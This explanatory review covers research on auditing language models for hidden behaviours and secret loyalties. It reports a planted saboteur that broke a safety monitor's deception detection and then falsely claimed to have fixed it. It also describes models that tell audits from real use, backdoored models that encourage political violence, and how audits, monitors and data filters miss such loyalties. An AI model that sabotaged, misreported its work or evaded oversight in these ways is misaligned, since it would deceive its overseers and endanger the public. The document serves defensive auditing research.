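Kane and colleagues tested another way of exposing a hidden behaviour, which is to fine-tune a model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour while allowing only a small share of its weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should learn to show it openly faster than a model that doesn't. In their tests, this method distinguished ordinary Qwen from all seven AuditBench models that had passed the check, even though the training examples were related to the planted behaviours but not identical to them.

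With this method, the auditor has to suspect the right behaviour but doesn't need to know what triggers it. That could suit a search for secret loyalties if there are few plausible principals, since an auditor could prepare examples of open support for each. Kane and colleagues excluded Secret Loyalty from the experiment, so they did not try this. They also did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

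### Catching saboteurs that do not hide

In January 2026, Anthropic ran a test that was closer to its real audits. The company already uses Claude models to write research code, generate training data and help assess new models, so a disloyal Claude could make its successors less safe. For this test, Treutlein and colleagues made three saboteurs and two benign models from Claude Sonnet 4.5. When one saboteur had to repair a crashing safety monitor, it made the functions that detect deception return nothing and reported that the monitor was fixed.

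An internal version of Petri, an AI agent that tests models in simulated conversations and tasks, produced about 2,100 transcripts for each audit from roughly 700 different instructions. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs. He gave each of the three saboteurs more than a 97% chance of being one, and each benign model less than a 50% chance. Random guessing would classify all five models correctly about 3% of the time, but one auditor and five models are too few to estimate how often such an audit would succeed.

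On its own, the agent singled out only the most blatant of the three saboteurs. It had collected clear evidence against the other two, and it almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts. But it lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other erratic behaviour. If ten incriminating transcripts out of 2,100 each scored nine points higher than the rest, they would raise the average by only about 0.04 points. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

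An audit can therefore find the evidence and still fail, in this case because of how the agent summarised it. The task was difficult partly because the benign models misbehaved more than ordinary Claude models. According to Treutlein and colleagues, the scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs if the benign models had behaved as well as the public Sonnet 4.5.

In other ways the test was easy. None of the three saboteurs had been trained in concealment, and all three sometimes committed sabotage openly. They were supposed to act only against Anthropic, but they also sabotaged some unrelated coding tasks, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. A model that only made its work slightly worse would be much harder to catch, since each failure could look like an honest mistake. The auditor might have to measure the model's average performance over many tasks,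 which Anthropic had not seen its agents do effectively.

The test also checked for models that harm Anthropic. A model secretly loyal to an Anthropic executive might have no reason to harm the company, and could behave well on every task until it had a chance to help that executive.

### Whether models can tell an audit from real use

A model that recognises an audit could behave well until the audit is over. Agents such as Petri have to invent the instructions, tools and files that the model sees, and these may look artificial. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how realistic such audits look. It showed an AI judge pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and recorded how often the judge mistook the audit for real use. A judge that could not tell them apart would make this mistake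 about half the time.

In coding tasks designed to tempt a model to cheat, the audits fooled the judge only 4.6% of the time. When the auditing agent had real system prompts, tool descriptions and code to work from, the figure rose to 32.8%. The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. This is mildly reassuring about that model's behaviour on those tasks, but a model with a reason to hide might react differently.

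High-stakes scenarios were harder to disguise. When the model learned that it was about to be shut down and could prevent this, the audits almost never fooled the judge, even with real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials as well raised it to 19.3%. An audit that simulates a coup would probably have the same problem, because the situation itself strongly suggests that someone is testing the model.

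### What developers audit and who checks them

According to Kane and colleagues, leading AI developers were auditing models for unwanted behaviour before release by 2026, mostly by prompting them and observing the answers. Anthropic has used agents in this work since the Claude 4 models of 2025. The company's July 2025 account describes a red-teaming agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. In tests, it found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person still had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Another agent builds tests for a behaviour that researchers specify, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with that behaviour from models without it.

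Agents like these can be very useful to an auditor who already suspects a particular loyalty, but it is less clear that they would find one unprompted. The public version of Petri starts from a standard set of scenarios, and *AuditBench* notes that most of them concern opportunities for sabotage. An auditor looking for secret loyalties would also want scenarios about elections, rival companies and individual politicians, and comparisons of how the model treats people in similar positions.

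Anthropic ran the saboteur test itself, with its own auditor, but there has been some checking between companies. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic used its auditing agent on models from OpenAI as well as its own. Anthropic found concerning behaviour in simulated tests of every model but judged none to be egregiously misaligned. It was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except OpenAI's o3.

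This partly implements Davidson's suggestion that companies have their models audit each other. But the most labour-intensive part of Anthropic's assessment was a behavioural audit, whereas Forethought also wanted outsiders to examine models' internals and training data.

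## Audits of models trained to favour one politician

In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger published *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, which describes models that encourage one politician's extreme supporters to act for him, even with violence or sabotage. The models are meant to treat everyone else as an ordinary assistant would. Their behaviour is far more dangerous than that of AuditBench's pro-Russia model, which only slants its answers. Lamerton and Roger trained this loyalty into three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open-weight chatbot, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters (1.5B, 7B and 32B). They call the results the first model organisms of narrow secret loyalties, though AuditBench's pro-Russia model came out two months earlier and is arguably one too.

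### What the models learned

The training conversations included counterexamples in which some users liked the politician but wanted nothing extreme, and others wanted to do something extreme for a different politician. The models learned not to encourage either group of users.

Lamerton and Roger tested the models on new conversations, written by a different AI model from the ones that wrote the training data. When users with extreme intent supported the favoured politician, models of all three sizes gave the harmful encouragement in about 70% of conversations (the activation rate). When the conversation was about that politician but the user had no extreme intent, the models withheld the encouragement in 97.5% to 98.5% of conversations (activation selectivity). The 7B model wrongly gave it in three of 200. When users with extreme intent supported another politician, the models withheld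 it in 99% or 100% of conversations (principal selectivity).

An AI judge labelled the conversations in which the model showed loyalty. Its labels matched human labels on 45 of 50 conversations, and the other five were all false positives, so the true activation rate is probably a little under 70%.

The counterexamples made the loyalty narrow. A 7B model trained without them also encouraged users in 39% of conversations where the user wanted to act against the politician, and in 19% where the user supported somebody else. It wrongly encouraged users most often when they supported politicians who resembled the intended one, in nine of 17 conversations about one of them but none of 11 about another. The samples are small, but they suggest that an attacker who wants a precise loyalty has to train the model on cases where it should not act.

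A conventional backdoor is much simpler. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained another 7B model to profess love for the politician in response to one odd sentence about a sunset. It did so every time after fewer than 900 examples, whereas the loyalty needed about 60,000 training conversations to reach 70%. They attribute the gap to the complexity of the loyal behaviour, which requires the model to recognise a kind of person across many wordings and respond to what that person wants. No single phrase triggers the loyalty, so an auditor can't search for one, but any of a great many conversations would reveal it if she thought to try it.

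An auditor would learn very little from everyday conversations with the loyal models, because on ordinary chat logs their next-token predictions were almost the same as the original models'. The average KL divergence, a measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, was below 0.006 nats.

### What auditors found at five levels of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger wanted to know how much an auditor must already suspect before black-box methods work, so they defined five levels of auditor knowledge. At each level they tried direct questions, prefilled answers, prefilled planning notes, user persona sampling, and text completion outside the chat format. For each technique, they sampled ten prompts three times, which gave 30 responses per model and level. The table gives the range of detection rates across the techniques and four models, including the one trained without counterexamples.

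| Level | What the auditor knows | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Also the activation condition | 0% |
| 4 | The principal, but not the activation condition | 0–17% |
| 5 | Both the principal and the activation condition | 0–33% |

None of the 1,800 responses at levels 1 to 3 revealed the loyalty. One reason may be that these models learned it only from conversations. Anthropic's Haiku model was trained on documents describing its flaw and could repeat what they said, but these models may have had no such description to repeat.

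The strict standard for detection also contributed to the zeros. A response counted only if it named the politician, identified extreme supporters as the activation condition, and described or showed the harmful encouragement. The politician's name alone did not count, though it would be an excellent lead. Lamerton and Roger also hand-checked only the responses that an AI judge had flagged, so they would not have noticed any detections the judge missed.

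Zero detections in 30 responses is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 11%, the upper limit of the Wilson 95% interval. With no successes in n attempts, that limit is z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96, which gives 3.84/33.84 for 30 attempts. A technique that worked 11% of the time would still fail 30 times in a row about 3% of the time. Pooling all five techniques for one model gives 150 attempts and lowers the limit to about 2.5%. Both limits assume that the responses are independent, but each set of 30 came from only ten prompts. Better prompts might also have produced some detections.

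Once the auditor knew the principal, direct questions worked best, succeeding in 10% of responses from the 1.5B and 32B models and 17% from the 7B model. They never succeeded at levels 1 to 3, where the auditor did not know the principal, but Forethought's summary of the research agenda on secret loyalties wrongly states that they never succeeded at all. The mistake probably comes from an earlier forum version of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, which used ten responses per test instead of 30 and recorded no successful interrogations.

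User persona sampling produced some of the clearest detections. In one case the auditor opened by naming the politician, and the 32B model wrote a user message asking for concrete plans, then supplied them. But models also generate false claims of loyalty when an auditor presses them. Of the 106 responses the judge flagged across all the static tests, 35 were false alarms. Lamerton and Roger could discard the false alarms because they knew what they had planted, but a real auditor would have to investigate them.

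### Why Petri needed a comparison

Petri, the auditing agent, can hold a whole conversation, so it is more likely to play the kind of user who activates the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger ran it 20 times for each model and level, and did the same with the untrained Qwen models. They compared four of the scores Petri gives each transcript, including how concerning it is and how far the model facilitates terrorism. They also labelled transcripts by hand.

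Petri's scores did not reliably separate the loyal models from the untrained ones until its instructions included both the principal and the activation condition. At the first three levels, it never activated the loyalty. When its instructions described the right kind of user but not the politician, Petri had to choose one, and a loyal model refuses an extremist who supports a different politician, just as a well-behaved assistant would. Petri's scores also measure harmfulness in general, and the untrained models sometimes gave harmful answers too, so a high score was not a sign of loyalty.

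When the auditor had full knowledge, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% of runs with the trained 1.5B model, 50% with the 7B model and 40% with the 32B model. These rates alone do not show that the audit succeeded, because the untrained 1.5B model, which had no loyalty to anyone, looked loyal in 70% of its runs. It was a weak model that often went along with extreme requests, and when a request happened to favour the politician, its compliance looked the same as loyalty. An auditor who compared the two 1.5B models on this measure alone would have identified the wrong one as loyal. The forum version of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* suggests that training on counterexamples made the loyal models more cautious than the originals in most other situations.

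Auditors can also compare a model's results for different politicians, which doesn't require the untrained model. Lamerton and Roger repeated the full-knowledge audit of the 7B model with four other names, and the real principal stood out on three of Petri's four scores. The static techniques showed the same pattern, detecting apparent loyalty to him in 18% of responses and to the others in 4% to 8%, although the confidence intervals overlap with 50 responses for each name.

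*A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI* describes an audit that had no untrained model for comparison. The audit examined *sl-organism-a-7b*, a 7B model that Lamerton released for a detection challenge in 2026 and that may or may not be one of the models in the paper. The model denied having any loyalty, then treated one company more leniently than another in otherwise identical scenarios. This is weak evidence of a planted loyalty, because an ordinary Qwen model might do the same.

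Petri had difficulty partly because the model showed its loyalty less often in Petri's conversations than in the test conversations, even when Petri had full instructions. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with better data could close this gap. That would make the loyalty more dangerous but might also make it easier to find, since the model would show it in more of the auditor's conversations.

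### The cost of searching for the principal

An auditor who doesn't know the principal could pair each candidate with every plausible activation condition and see which combination produces unusual behaviour. Lamerton and Roger consider this kind of brute-force search prohibitively expensive. To take an invented example, testing 50 possible principals under 20 possible conditions, with 20 Petri runs per combination, would require 50 × 20 × 20 = 20,000 audits, each a conversation that a judge then has to score.

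A large developer could probably afford this hypothetical search for an important model. It is roughly ten times as large as Anthropic's saboteur test, which produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. The auditor could also begin with fewer runs. If the loyalty appears half the time under the right combination, five runs per combination will miss it only about 3% of the time, and a first pass over 1,000 combinations takes 5,000 audits. She would still have to deal with chance findings, because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag about 50 innocent combinations out of 1,000.

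*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* is more optimistic about such searches, partly because an auditor has to catch a loyalty only once per principal. That helps if the loyalty appears under many conditions. If the loyalty is narrow, an auditor with a short list of principals still has to guess the activation condition, and an attacker can choose almost any condition. Lamerton and Roger's condition required a user who was extreme, wanted to take real action for the politician, and did not seem to be a researcher testing the model. An auditor might easily leave that combination off a list of 20 conditions. Lamerton and Roger recommend that auditors start with the most threatening candidates and use similarity of meaning to shorten the list of conditions.

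### Finding the loyalty in the training data

Access to training data was decisive in Anthropic's blind auditing game, and examining that data can spare auditors much of this guesswork. Lamerton and Roger mixed the conversations that teach the loyalty into ordinary chat logs, at 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total. The loyalty still activated in 55.5% to 64.5% of the relevant test conversations. Because the experiment lowered the percentage by adding ordinary chat logs, the models saw about the same amount of loyalty data each time, so the results don't show that a handful of examples would be enough.

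Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated 100 random conversations from each mixture on a five-point scale of concern. Of the conversations it gave the top rating, five of seven were poisoned in the 12.5% mixture, three of five in the 6.25% mixture, and one of three in the 3.125% mixture. Random picks would do at least this well about 0.05%, 0.2% and 9% of the time, respectively. Haiku therefore clearly beat chance on the two stronger mixtures, but the one poisoned conversation it caught in the weakest could be luck. The Wilson interval for one in three is 6% to 79%.

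Lamerton and Roger argue that finding one poisoned conversation is enough evidence of tampering, because nobody has an innocent reason to train a chatbot on conversations in which it coaches political violence. In the weakest mixture, the other two top-rated conversations were ordinary chats with explicit content, so a reviewer would have found the poisoned one by reading only three conversations. The argument is good when poisoned conversations are this blatant and this common. If only one conversation in 1,000 were poisoned, a random sample of 100 would contain none about 90% of the time. The monitor would have to be run on far more of the data, and reviewers would have to sort through many more false alarms.

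A more serious objection is that poisoned data may not look suspicious. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge this, citing *Subliminal Learning* by Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) and *Phantom Transfer* by Draganov and colleagues (2026) as evidence that attackers may be able to craft data that a monitor would pass. According to Forethought, this research shows that traits can carry over through training data even after filtering. An attacker might also split the poisoning between early and late training, so that neither part looks suspicious alone. The research agenda still lists it as an open question whether such data can teach a model to pursue somebody's interests. If it can, the monitoring result will apply only to attackers who don't disguise their poisoned data.

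### White-box tests

The loyalty has to be somewhere in the model's weights, even if the training data looks innocent. The conference abstract of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* calls white-box auditing and dataset monitoring "likely necessary complements" to black-box techniques. But the paper tests no white-box method, and its case for them rests on earlier work in which simple classifiers detected backdoors from a model's internal activity. *AI Integrity* (2026) also recommends combining white-box tests with audits of the training data, but warns that white-box methods have significant problems. One may be that a narrow loyalty leaves only a faint trace, as Forethought suggests.

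There seems to be no published white-box test of Lamerton and Roger's models. The closest is *LoyalLens*, in which the GitHub user 2vane trained small Qwen models to be loyal to fictional principals. Each loyal model had a control trained on the same data except for about 120 tokens in the answers. 2vane reports that a classifier using the models' internal activity distinguished the loyal models from their controls perfectly, even on prompts that never mentioned the principal.

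2vane contrasts this with the 0% detection rate of Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits, but the two tasks are very different. The classifier could learn from a loyal model and a nearly identical one without the loyalty, while the black-box auditors had to work out an unknown loyalty from a model's answers. An auditor with only a suspect model has no second model to compare it with, and to make one she would need to know which parts of the training data to change. A classifier trained for one principal also failed to transfer to another.
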